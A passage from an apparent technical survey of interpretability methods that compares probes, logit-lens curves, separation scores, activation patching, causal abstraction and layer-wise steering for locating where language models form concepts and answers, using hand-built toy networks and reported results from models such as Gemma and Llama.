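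Henry compared the two methods on six models. Logistic regression averaged 0.998 out of 1, and the difference-of-means direction averaged 0.965. If a method's score is already close to 1 at the first layer, its curve across layers can't show where the concept forms.

### Separation over a range of layers

In a companion paper, Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that the best layer captures only the peak of a longer process. To follow the process, Henry measures the separation of the two groups, A and B, at every layer:

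S(l) = ‖D_l‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

The numerator is the distance between the group averages. The denominator is the typical spread within a group, because the trace (tr) of a covariance matrix Σ sums the variance over all dimensions. Velocity, a second measure, is the change in S from one layer to the next, after smoothing over three layers. Coherence, a third, is the share of the variance in both groups together that lies along the most variable direction. Henry points out that this direction may be unrelated to the concept.

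S has no ceiling, but it does not measure decodability. Suppose a layer has a within-group variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 300 others. If the group averages are 4 apart, S is 4/√400 = 0.2, whichever direction the gap lies in. A classifier using the gap could get 98% of cases right if the gap lies in a low-variance direction, but only 58% if it lies in the high-variance one. Henry acknowledges that layers with equal S can differ in this way.

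S does not track output alignment either. In the toy model with "are" and "is", S rises from 8 to 11.3 when the block copies the subject's number into the output direction. If the block had doubled y instead, S would have risen to 16, but the unembedding would still have chosen the verb at chance.

Henry applied these measures to seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. An algorithm splits the curve of S at the low points between its peaks, and Henry calls each piece a concept allocation zone. On average, each model had 2.20 zones per concept. For causation in OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, S peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23.

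Whether a concept has several peaks depends on how small a bump counts as one. In GPT-2-XL, a detector that ignored peaks less prominent than 10% of the maximum found one zone for each concept. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% added second zones for credibility, negation and temporal order. Some of these are far from the first zone. Credibility, for example, peaks at layer 9 and, more strongly, at layer 45 of 48. The difference-of-means direction also changes between peaks. Across 34 cases with several peaks, each concept's average cosine between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Henry leaves open whether these are two representations or one that changes gradually.

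"Concept depth" is ambiguous when a concept has several peaks. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that concepts formed in a similar order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473 that was positive in all 26 models tested. The second version, from August, withdrew this claim. A new calculation on 29 models placed each concept at the zone with the highest overall score, which combines prominence, coherence and width, and gave a median of 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Placing each concept at its tallest peak instead gave 0.43. The order of concepts therefore depends on how depth is defined, and the theory does not settle which definition to use.

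The second version also cut the average number of zones from 3.4 to 2.20 and confirmed none of the seven predictions Henry had made in advance. One prediction was that shallow peaks reflect individual words and deep peaks reflect combinations of words. But the directions at both kinds of peak were almost orthogonal to the embeddings of related words, with no difference between shallow and deep peaks.

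All these depths also depend on the sentences, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Human raters later examined a larger set written by several models and found that the moral valence pairs contrasted good with bad instead of moral content with neutral content. The curve for moral valence may therefore describe a different distinction from the one in its name.

### Where a concept's direction settles

*Geometric Evolution Maps* follows the difference-of-means direction through each zone, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285. Noise in the estimates can't easily explain such a large change. When Henry split the sentences in half and estimated the direction at the peak layer from each half, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. Gemma-2-2B was an exception at 0.760, so its directions are less certain.

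Henry treats the direction as settled at the first layer after a zone. On average, this layer was 0.911 of the way through the model for the severity of threats and 0.895 for certainty. Specificity (whether a sentence is specific or vague) settled earliest, at a median of 0.607. These figures come from the highest-scoring zone for each concept in 23 models.

The late values are partly built into the method, because the deepest zone always ends at the last layer, whatever the curve looks like, and these zones make up 45% of the total. The method takes the boundary from the low point in S, which isn't a direct measure of settling. At boundaries before the last layer, the cosine between one layer's direction and the next averaged 0.828, so the direction was still turning, though more slowly than inside a zone. A depth of 0.911 is therefore better read as where a zone ends than as where a concept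 becomes stable.

"Rotation" may also be a misleading word for what happens. Let d_k be the difference between the two groups' average outputs from block k. Because each block adds its output to the stream,

D_l = D_0 + d_1 + d_2 + … + d_l

holds exactly. A cosine of 0.285 would result if the blocks in a zone left the old difference in place and added a new one at right angles to it, 3.4 times as long. The toy block did the same on a smaller scale, turning the direction by 45 degrees.

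An explanation would need the individual terms of this sum as well as the layer curve. Each d_k is a sum over heads and the feed-forward part, so a researcher could work out which components moved the groups apart. The dot product of each contribution with the difference between two rows of W_U would show which components moved the groups towards one answer and away from another. S(l) and the cosines use only the total D_l, so they can't distinguish a block that made a concept easier to detect from one that aligned it with the output.

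Describing concept formation over a range of layers therefore adds detail but doesn't explain it. The detail gives theories more to account for, since a theory that predicts a single rise for each concept would be wrong in many of these models. But the zones cover every layer by construction, so a layer's presence in one is no evidence that the layer matters. Henry says that a zone "does not locate causation", and the ablation results in the two papers are consistent with this.

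### Concept directions and the unembedding

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, compared concept directions with W_U itself. Write γ(w) for the row of W_U that belongs to token w. Leaving Norm aside, moving the stream by a vector v changes that token's logit by γ(w) · v. The average squared change over the vocabulary is

average of (γ(w) · v)² = Σ_i λ_i (v · u_i)²

Here the u_i are the eigenvectors of the average of γ(w)γ(w)ᵀ, with eigenvalues λ_i. A step of fixed length along an eigenvector changes the logits more, on average, when its eigenvalue is larger.

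Acharya and colleagues took 27 contrasts between pairs of words, such as different forms of a verb, and computed the difference-of-means direction for each from final-layer activations. They then gave each direction a score. The score is zero if the direction's squared length is spread over the eigenvectors in proportion to their eigenvalues, and negative if more of it lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The average score was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.282 across models.

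A random direction would produce much of that figure, because it spreads its length evenly over all the eigenvectors and so already scores between −0.16 and −0.28. Concept directions scored lower than matched random ones in 13 of the 17 models, and averaged 0.082 lower across all 17. The contrast is clearer with directions that Acharya and colleagues built by subtracting the rows of W_U for the same pairs of words. These scored between 0.046 and 0.103 in the four models tested against a baseline, while random pairs of rows gave negative scores.

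This helps explain why a concept can be easy to separate but barely affect the output. A probe can put as large a weight on a direction as separating the concept requires, even when W_U's fixed response to that direction is small. A concept direction may still affect the two relevant tokens, because the score is an average over the vocabulary and the two kinds of direction overlap.

The spectrum does not explain when alignment happens. The average score was −0.009 at the embeddings, −0.171 after the first block, −0.295 halfway through the network and −0.277 at the end. Acharya and colleagues interpret this as the model rotating concepts into quiet directions, though a random direction would get about the same score as the concepts do after the first block. More importantly, the concepts do not markedly return to the loud directions in the later layers, where Billa found that answers become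 output-aligned.

The choice of activations may be the reason. The vectors come from positions where the model is reading the words in each pair and predicting what comes next, so the word it has just read does not have to be output-aligned. Billa's prompts would be a better test because the concept is the answer. One could take the difference in activations between prompts whose answer is "Thursday" and prompts whose answer is "Friday", and compute its score at every layer of Gemma. A jump around layer 19 would link the spectrum to output alignment, whereas a flat curve would mean that the quiet directions have little to do with the delay.

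## What a layer curve leaves undetermined

The probes, lenses and separation scores described so far all start from the vectors a network produces on ordinary prompts. Networks that find the answer in different ways can produce the same curves, and sometimes even the same vectors. Small networks with hand-set weights show this most clearly, because whoever sets the weights knows the right explanation in advance. For the same reason, Sharkey and colleagues suggest testing interpretability methods on such networks.

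### Three networks with the same curves

Each network here has four layers and completes two prompts: "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris". The vocabulary has one other token, "the". At the last position, the residual stream consists of three numbers, (a, t, m), and the unembedding gives

logit(Rome) = a

logit(Paris) = −a

logit(the) = t

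The number m does not affect any logit, so a network can use it for storage. (These examples leave out Norm because, as in the earlier toy model, RMSNorm would not change the ranking.)

Let c be 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre. The stream at the landmark's own position holds c at every layer. In all three networks, an attention head in layer 1 copies c from there into m, and layers 2 and 3 add nothing. The networks differ in how they get the answer into a:

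- In the network called Read, the feed-forward part of layer 4 reads m and adds 3m to a.
- In Fetch, nothing reads m. An attention head in layer 4 reads c from the landmark's position and adds 3c to a.
- In Unmask, layer 1 already adds 3c to a. But the word "in" gives "the" a score of 5, so the answer stays in second place until the feed-forward part of layer 4 subtracts 4 from t.

In Read and Fetch, t is 1 throughout. On the Colosseum prompt, the vectors at the last position are as follows.

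| After layer | Read | Fetch | Unmask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (3, 5, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (3, 5, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (3, 5, 1) |
| 4 | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |

On the Louvre prompt, a and m change sign. In all three networks, "the" has the highest logit after layers 1 to 3, and the correct city has the highest logit after layer 4. Common words similarly ranked highest in the early-layer readings of Gupta and colleagues. The logit lens therefore has an accuracy of 0 after each of the first three layers and 1 after the fourth. A probe that checks the sign of m has an accuracy of 1 after every layer.

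### Why the curves agree

Read and Fetch agree because their vectors are identical. Write k for the copy of c at the landmark's position. Layer 4 adds 3m to a in Read and 3k in Fetch, but layer 1 has copied k into m, so m = k on every prompt. Any blend of the two would also give the same result:

amount added to a = 3(w·m + (1 − w)·k)

Read has w = 1 and Fetch has w = 0, and infinitely many networks lie in between. A probe, a lens or a separation score is a function of the vectors at the last position, so it must give the same value for every w. More prompts or a better probe would not help, because the formulas disagree only when m and k differ, and no prompt makes them differ.

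We could tell Read from Fetch by recording the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts separately, because a different part writes the answer in each. But this doesn't work for every pair of mechanisms. Suppose attention in layer 4 copies k into a fourth number, n, just before the feed-forward part runs. The feed-forward part could then read either m or n, and every component would have the same output in both cases. The weights would still differ, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that we already have all the weights of a real model, and they don't give us an explanation that a person can follow.

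Unmask's vectors differ from those of Read and Fetch, and its curve matches theirs only because accuracy records only which token ranks first. The difference between the two cities' logits, which equals 2a, is 0, 0, 0, 6 in Read and Fetch but 6, 6, 6, 6 in Unmask. Measuring this difference therefore distinguishes Unmask from the other two without any experiment on the network.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend logit differences for this reason. In one example, they copied activations into GPT-2 Medium at different layers, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The right answer's rank improved sharply at around layer 15, where its logit passed those of the last tokens ranked above it. A modest rise in the logit difference at around layer 17 produced a jump in the answer's probability. They add that a logit difference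 can also rise because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

Billa found that lens accuracy for arithmetic in Gemma was zero at every layer below 18. Gemma could still be like Unmask, a network in which the right number beats the other numbers early on but some unrelated token outranks them all. *PatchLens* (2026) similarly warns that information the model relies on may never appear as the top-ranked token. Comparing the right number's logit with those of other numbers would help determine whether this happens in Gemma.

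### Changing the network instead of watching it

To separate Read from Fetch, an experimenter has to create a state in which m and k differ. Geiger and colleagues define such experiments by treating a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An *intervention* replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a fixed value. All other mechanisms stay the same, and everything that depends on the changed variables is recomputed. In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, the fixed value is the one the variable takes on another prompt.

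Two such swaps are enough here. In both, the network runs on the Colosseum prompt with one vector replaced by its counterpart from a run on the Louvre prompt. The first swap replaces the whole vector at the last position after layer 3, and the second replaces what layer 4 adds at that position.

| Network | Answer after swapping the layer 3 vector | Answer after swapping layer 4's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
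| Read | Paris | Paris |
| Fetch | Rome | Paris |
| Unmask | Paris | Rome |

Swapping the vector has no effect on Fetch because the head in layer 4 reads the landmark's position, which still holds the Colosseum. Swapping layer 4's output has no effect on Unmask because layer 4 subtracts 4 from t whatever the landmark is. Each network gives a different pair of results.

m is decodable in all three networks but causally used only in Read. Setting m to −1 after layer 3 would change "Rome" to "Paris" in Read but have no effect in Fetch or Unmask. Something similar could explain why Billa failed to steer Gemma at layer 13.

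*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The lowest rung contains questions about association (does A correlate with B?), the middle rung contains questions about intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top rung contains counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states the formal result that a question on one rung cannot in general be reduced to the rung below. Read and Fetch are an example, since every association at the last position is the same in both, but an intervention gives different results.

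Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged a claim's strength partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure may reflect the field's usual wording as much as its mistakes.

### Direct and indirect effects

A swap can also measure how much of an effect passes through a given place. Let x be the Louvre prompt and x′ the Colosseum prompt. Let Y be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and let Z be the vector at the last position after layer 3. Write Z(x) for the value of Z on prompt x, and Y(x; Z ← z) for the output on x when an experimenter holds Z at z. Geiger and colleagues' definitions then become

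total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

indirect effect through Z = Y(x′) − Y(x′; Z ← Z(x))

direct effect = Y(x′) − Y(x; Z ← Z(x′))

The total effect is 6 − (−6) = 12 in all three networks. In Read and Unmask, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect equals the total effect of 12, which means that Z *completely mediates* the effect of the prompt. In Fetch, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 12. A direct effect bypasses Z but may still pass through many other components.

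For a blend with w = 0.25, the indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is 9. Swapping Z lowers a from 3 to 1.5, which is still above the score of 1 for "the", so the model still answers "Rome". An experimenter who recorded only the top answer would conclude that Z plays no part, even though a quarter of the effect passes through it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In the blend, the two effects add up to the total because layer 4 only adds and multiplies by constants. Real networks are less tidy, and the direction of the swap can then decide what it finds. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. Copying an activation from a normal ("clean") run into a run on an altered ("corrupted") prompt tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour:

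Y(corrupted; Z ← Z(clean)) ≈ Y(clean)

Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour:

Y(clean; Z ← Z(corrupted)) differs from Y(clean)

Suppose that the output depends on two components, A and B, and that the corrupted prompt switches both of them off.

| The output needs | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
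| --- | --- | --- |
| both A and B | no effect | output lost |
| either A or B | output restored | no effect |

If the output needs both, A is necessary but not sufficient. By the definitions above, the indirect effect through A and the direct effect each equal the total effect, so they add up to twice the total. If either one is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary, and the indirect and direct effects are both zero.

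Automated searches have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores one component at a time and discards any whose restoration has no effect. When the output depends on both components A and B, the search discards whichever it tries first and keeps the other, so the search order determines which one the explanation includes.

The either-or case is common enough in language models to matter, because some attention heads take over when others fail. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls it overdetermination and argues that it makes experiments systematically miss causes. The paper also discusses chains in which A affects B and B affects C, but A does not affect C. For example, a head might raise a score from 1 to 2, and a neuron might fire whenever the score is above 0. Setting the score to −1 would stop the neuron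 from firing, but removing the head would not.

Sufficiency is a particularly poor guide to depth. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 uses the combination to produce "Prize". Both are essential, but restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to restore "Prize" because that output already reflects what the head copied. In Read, swapping the vector at the last position changes the answer to "Paris" whether the swap is made after layer 1, 2 or 3. The effect of the swap is flat when plotted against depth, so it doesn't show that the decisive write comes in layer 4.

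Joshi and colleagues object that the average effect of a swap cannot establish necessity, which is a counterfactual claim about a particular prompt. This objection seems less serious for a single activation. A network with fixed weights has no hidden randomness in its logits, so an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed and see what would have happened. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts, because the experimenter must first decide which activations represent a city before testing what the model would have done had it represented a different one.

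### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way of testing that decision. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and an *alignment*, which assigns a set of activations to each variable of the algorithm and specifies how to translate their values. Activations that the algorithm doesn't need can be left over. Write τ for the translation of a whole run of the network, and ω(i) for the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

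τ(network under i) = algorithm under ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. This requirement is much stronger than matching answers on ordinary prompts.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. For (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. For (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), only the second pair matches, so the answer is also false. If the algorithm runs on the first input but uses the second input's result for the first pair, neither pair counts as matching, and it answers true, which it does for neither input alone. A network that also switches to true when the experimenter makes the same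 swap in the neurons aligned with the first pair's result is unlikely to pass this test by accident. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that passes for all combinations of inputs.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm so well, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For example, the algorithm "find the landmark's city, then output it" has one intermediate variable, the city. With two prompts, there are four ways to choose which prompt to run and which to copy from. Aligning the variable with a location that doesn't affect the output still scores 0.5, because in two of the four cases both prompts are the same and the swap should change nothing.

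| Location of the city variable, after layer 3 | Read | Fetch | Unmask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m, at the last position | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k, at the landmark's position | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a, at the last position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The same algorithm describes all three networks, and only its location differs. The algorithm contains no layer numbers, so even a perfect match would not explain why the last step in Read happens in layer 4 when m is ready after layer 1. If the experimenter uses a learned map to find the location, a high score is easier to get and is weaker evidence of a match.

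### How many explanations survive

Interventions rule out some rival explanations but may leave many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to try every sub-network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons. They also used swaps to test two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different alignments.

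The 159 alignments are a more serious problem than the 85 sub-networks. Each sub-network is sufficient on its own, and a network can contain several sufficient parts at once, as in the either-or case. The alignments, however, passed a causal test. Still, XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there were few distinct swaps to tell the alignments apart. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, so language models, which also learn many tasks, may have fewer too. But larger networks had more valid explanations. With five neurons per hidden layer instead of two, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700.

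*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for the same problem in pretrained language models from three families. It tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a typical experiment would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

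Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants steering to work, but whether it answers the question of depth depends on how the explanations that meet this standard differ. If they differ only in which neurons in layer 19 write the answer, the layer is still settled, but the question remains open if some of them place the decisive step in layer 12.

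### What layer curves can still do

A defender of locating methods can reply that a curve doesn't have to provide an explanation by itself, because it can help rule out mechanisms. A feed-forward part has access only to its own position, so Read could not work if the last position held no information about the landmark after layer 3, but Fetch could. A probe that scored at chance there would be evidence against Read, though not conclusive evidence, because probes can miss information that the model uses, as happened in the image models that count objects.

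The logit lens can exclude some possibilities with more certainty because its readout is the same at every layer. If its accuracy across four layers is 0, 0, 0, 1, then layer 4 must have raised the answer's score or lowered its rivals' scores. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens instead of the tuned lens because the paper studies how close each layer comes to a state from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what that state would become after further processing.

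Curves also greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers has eight attention heads and a feed-forward network, which makes 234 components. Testing them one at a time is easy, but an experimenter can detect components that can replace each other only by changing them together, and there are 27,261 pairs. In Billa's arithmetic results, accuracy rose mainly in layers 21 to 23, which contain 27 components and 351 pairs.

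The saving is worthwhile only if the curve points to the right blocks. In Unmask, an experimenter following the accuracy curve would go to layer 4 and find a component that suppresses "the", while one following the logit difference would go to layer 1, where the city's name gets its score. In Read, both curves lead to the feed-forward part that writes the answer, but an experimenter who stopped there would miss the head in layer 1 that supplies m. It therefore makes sense to start where the logit difference rises and trace the inputs of the components there back through earlier layers.

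## Steering at one layer at a time

Steering is the simplest way to intervene on a layer, since it only adds a vector to the residual stream. Researchers can steer at each layer in turn, plot the effect by layer, and compare the resulting curve with those from probes and lenses.

### How to steer at a layer

Suppose we want to push Gemma-2-2B towards the answer "November". Billa uses the difference-of-means direction at layer l, written d_l. This is the average vector of the prompts whose correct answer is "November" minus the average vector of the other prompts in the family.

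The next step is to run one of the other prompts up to layer l, add the direction, and let the remaining blocks work on the altered vector:

h_l ← h_l + α·d_l

The number α sets the steering strength, and each layer has its own direction. Billa scores the result by ΔP, the average rise in the target token's probability.

ΔP is easy to interpret, but it misses effects on unlikely tokens. If "November" starts with a probability of one in a million, raising its logit by 3 multiplies that probability by about 20, and ΔP still rounds to zero. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by measuring how far steering shifts the gap between two logits:

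shift = [logit(new) − logit(old)] after − [logit(new) − logit(old)] before

Neither score suits open-ended text. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards an emotion and use a separate classifier to rate what it writes. They also scale the added vector to a fixed share of the stream's length at each layer, to make the layers easier to compare.

The experimenter must also decide which tokens to edit. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four common choices: every token of the prompt, only its last token, every token the model generates, or all of these together. The choice affects how strong the steering must be. In Gemma, the paper used factors of up to 5 when editing every prompt token and up to 50 when editing only the last one.

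### Billa's correlations

Billa's main claim is that A_lin, the accuracy of the logit lens at a layer, predicts where steering will work. Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between A_lin and ΔP ranged from +0.72 to +0.87 in the five families (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies).

Both quantities rise with depth, as do many others. Billa also measured how much the later blocks amplify a small random push. This amplification mostly falls with depth, and for arithmetic its rank correlation with ΔP was −0.99, stronger than that of A_lin. To control for depth, Billa pooled all 130 combinations of family and layer and computed the partial correlation between A_lin and ΔP with the layer index held fixed, which was +0.507. Within individual families, the correlation remained significant for four but not for geography (+0.372, p = 0.067).

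This control is limited because it removes a straight-line trend, whereas A_lin stays at zero for most of the network and then jumps. Two quantities that jump at similar depths for unrelated reasons would also pass it. Neighbouring layers also have similar values, so the 130 points provide much less evidence than 130 independent measurements would.

Billa also asked which concepts respond to steering. Across the original families, the correlation between the highest A_lin at any layer and the largest ΔP was only +0.18, which was not significant, perhaps because the families differ in format and in the number of possible answers. Billa therefore built families with two answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with matching templates and about equal numbers of prompts for each answer. Across the 23 or 24 of these families that each model could be tested on, the correlation was between +0.86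 and +0.91 in five models.

Part of this correlation comes from a floor effect. In 12 of Gemma's 24 families, A_lin never reached 0.1 and steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.024. These families are all in the bottom corner of the plot, which raises the correlation regardless of how the other families behave. Among the other 12, the correlation was +0.52, and a value that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. In Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, the correlation among families above the floor was still +0.86 and +0.84, so the relationship is more than a floor effect in the larger models.

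In the London-to-Paris test, steering Gemma at layer 22 made it place Big Ben in Paris, but steering at layer 13 did not. The test had a similar result in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. Steering OLMo at layer 13 made it complete "The capital of England is" with "Paris", but steering at layer 8, the middle of the network, changed nothing. The logit lens ranked the right city first on 60% of prompts at OLMo's layer 13 and on none at layer 8.

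### Why the logit lens predicts steering

Much of this relationship follows from how the direction is built. Write γ(t) for the row of W_U that belongs to the target token t, and treat the scale in Norm as a constant. The logit lens then gives t a score of γ(t) · h_l. Averaging over each group of prompts and subtracting gives

average lens score on target prompts − average lens score on other prompts = γ(t) · d_l

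Adding d_l to the stream with α = 1 raises the target's final logit by γ(t) · d_l if the later blocks' outputs stay the same. This direct effect of steering equals the gap that the logit lens shows between the two groups. Wherever the lens separates the groups well, adding d_l must therefore push the output towards the target, unless later blocks cancel the effect.

Billa makes a similar argument, calling the read-out "approximately linear" and treating this as the mechanism behind the correlation. The argument is a good reason to trust A_lin as a guide to steering. But it makes the correlation poor evidence about depth, because steering and the lens both work at layer 22 for the same reason, which is that the answer is already output-aligned there. Why the answer becomes output-aligned at that layer remains unexplained.

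Steering before that point is more informative, because any effect has to pass through later blocks. In the toy model with "are" and "is", the average difference between plural and singular prompts before the block is (0, 4). Adding it to the singular vector (0.5, −2) gives (0.5, 2). If the block reads y, it adds (2, 0), and the model outputs "are". In the version where a head reads the number from the word "keys", the head still adds (−2, 0), and the model still outputs "is". Steering after the block changes the output to "are" in both versions.

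In Gemma's middle layer, steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.006 in any of the five families. Billa's explanation is that the code is nonlinear, and another possibility is that later blocks don't use the information. A simpler possibility is that the target's logit rose, but too little to show up in ΔP.

The two families that Billa discusses as failures fit the account of direct effects. For parity (whether a number is even or odd), A_lin reached 0.265, but ΔP was only +0.006. The average vectors for the two answers were 13.9 apart, compared with 112.5 for continents, and the direction ranked more than 15,000 other tokens above "odd". A_lin can still be fairly high because it does not measure how well the answers are separated. With two equally common answers, a lens that ranked the same word first on every prompt would score 0.5, and no two-answer family in Gemma exceeded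 0.495.

Gender is less clearly a failure. In the text, Billa reports a ΔP of +0.012, but the full results list +0.151 for the same family, the third-largest effect of all. Billa attributes the smaller figure to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that would still leave room for a rise of 0.6. The family with the answers "plant" and "animal" may be a better example of a failure, since A_lin reached 0.489 but ΔP was only +0.038.

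Steering near the output can do little more than insert a word. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt reproduced a substantial part of the gain.

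### Choosing a layer

Billa also compared four ways of choosing a layer in Gemma. The table gives ΔP at the best layer found by trying all 26, at the layer with the highest A_lin (excluding the suspect final layer), at the second-to-last layer, and at the layer where a linear probe was most accurate.

| Family | Best of all layers | Highest A_lin | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
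| Sequences | +0.350 | +0.350 | +0.350 | +0.004 |
| Word changes | +0.244 | +0.243 | +0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | +0.149 | +0.149 | +0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | +0.130 | +0.130 | +0.120 | +0.113 |
| Geography | +0.084 | +0.084 | +0.066 | +0.034 |

For sequences, steering at the layer the probe chose loses nearly all of the effect. (In another comparison, Billa reports +0.157 instead of +0.350 for the same layer, which is still far above +0.004.) The probe did well at every layer, so small differences that may be noise decided which layer came first. For arithmetic, the probe's choice was almost as good as the best layer.

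In these five families, the fixed rule of steering just before the end does nearly as well as A_lin and requires no measurement. A_lin would be more useful for concepts that respond best at other depths, which are common.

### The token that the edit changes

Haim and McNamee studied calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their 144 prompts combine 12 intervals with 12 months, in the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They read only the logits of the 12 months, and by that measure Llama was right on 95% of the prompts, Mistral on 85% and Qwen on 70%.

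They steered in two ways. The first method edits an input token. To turn January into February, they subtracted the average vector for "January" from the average for "February" at a given layer, and added the difference at the month's position. They did the same for the interval. The second method edits the last token, where the model produces the answer, by adding the difference between the average last-token vectors for two predicted months.

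Editing the input tokens shifted the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while editing the last token shifted it in the last third. The same pattern appeared with days of the week and hours on a clock. The depth at which the switch occurred differed between tasks by no more than 2.5% of the network's depth.

The late start for the last token has a simple explanation. Each answer month comes from 12 prompts, which between them use every starting month once and every interval once. Suppose that at some layer the last token's vector is just a sum of one part for the month and another for the interval:

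h = f(month) + g(interval)

The average of h is then the same for every answer, since each average includes all 12 values of f and all 12 values of g, so the steering direction between any two answers is zero and adding it does nothing. (This is exact only for a model that gets every prompt right.) So the curve for the last token shows roughly when that position begins to hold a combination of month and interval from which the answer can be read, not when it begins to respond to steering in general.

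The curve for input tokens shows how far into the model later blocks continue to read them. It falls at about the depth where the other curve rises, which is consistent with attention collecting the month and interval and the answer forming at the last position soon afterwards. This gives evidence about the order of the steps, which a logit lens curve does not. It does not explain why these steps happen only two thirds of the way through the model, since both words are available at their own positions from the start.

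Haim and McNamee also tried changing only a vector's angle or only its length. At the last token, changing the angle in the late layers was enough to move the answer, while changing the length had almost no effect at any layer. We would expect this from the output step, because the final Norm discards length. It is harder to understand why angle-only edits fail at the input tokens, since they give January's vector the average direction of February's, which should imitate February well.

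### Two results that seem to disagree

Billa reports that steering works at late layers but not at early ones. Sakata, Ito and colleagues found the reverse in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They asked models which category an entity belongs to, such as Japan for Tokyo, and tried to change the answer by adding a direction for the new category and subtracting one for the old. They counted an edit as successful if the new category became more likely than the old one. The success rates in Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

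| Layers edited | Share of successful edits |
| --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |
| all | 0.56 |

Random directions added at every layer succeeded in 0.0014 of cases, so edits in layers 21 to 30 were close to useless.

However, Sakata and colleagues edited the last token of the entity's name, while Billa took the lens readings at the end of the prompt and presumably added the directions there too. The two studies may therefore each have measured one of the two curves that Haim and McNamee found in a single task. Once attention has copied the needed information from "Tokyo", changing the vector at that position is too late, which is also the reason Sakata and colleagues suggest for the drop.

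Token position explains the direction of the disagreement better than it explains the exact depths. Haim and McNamee and Sakata and colleagues all used Llama 3.1 8B, where two thirds of the network is about 21 layers. Edits to the month still worked well after layer 12, but edits to the entity had almost stopped working by then. Perhaps the model looks up an entity's category earlier than it does arithmetic. The scoring also differed. Haim and McNamee counted any shift between two logits, while Sakata and colleagues counted only cases where the new category overtook the old one.

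Sakata and colleagues estimated one direction for each category and used it at every layer, so the directions may also fit some layers better than others. Poor fit is probably not the main problem, because each direction would then work best near the layer where they estimated it. In Llama this seems to have been layer 12, which is in a band where almost every edit failed.

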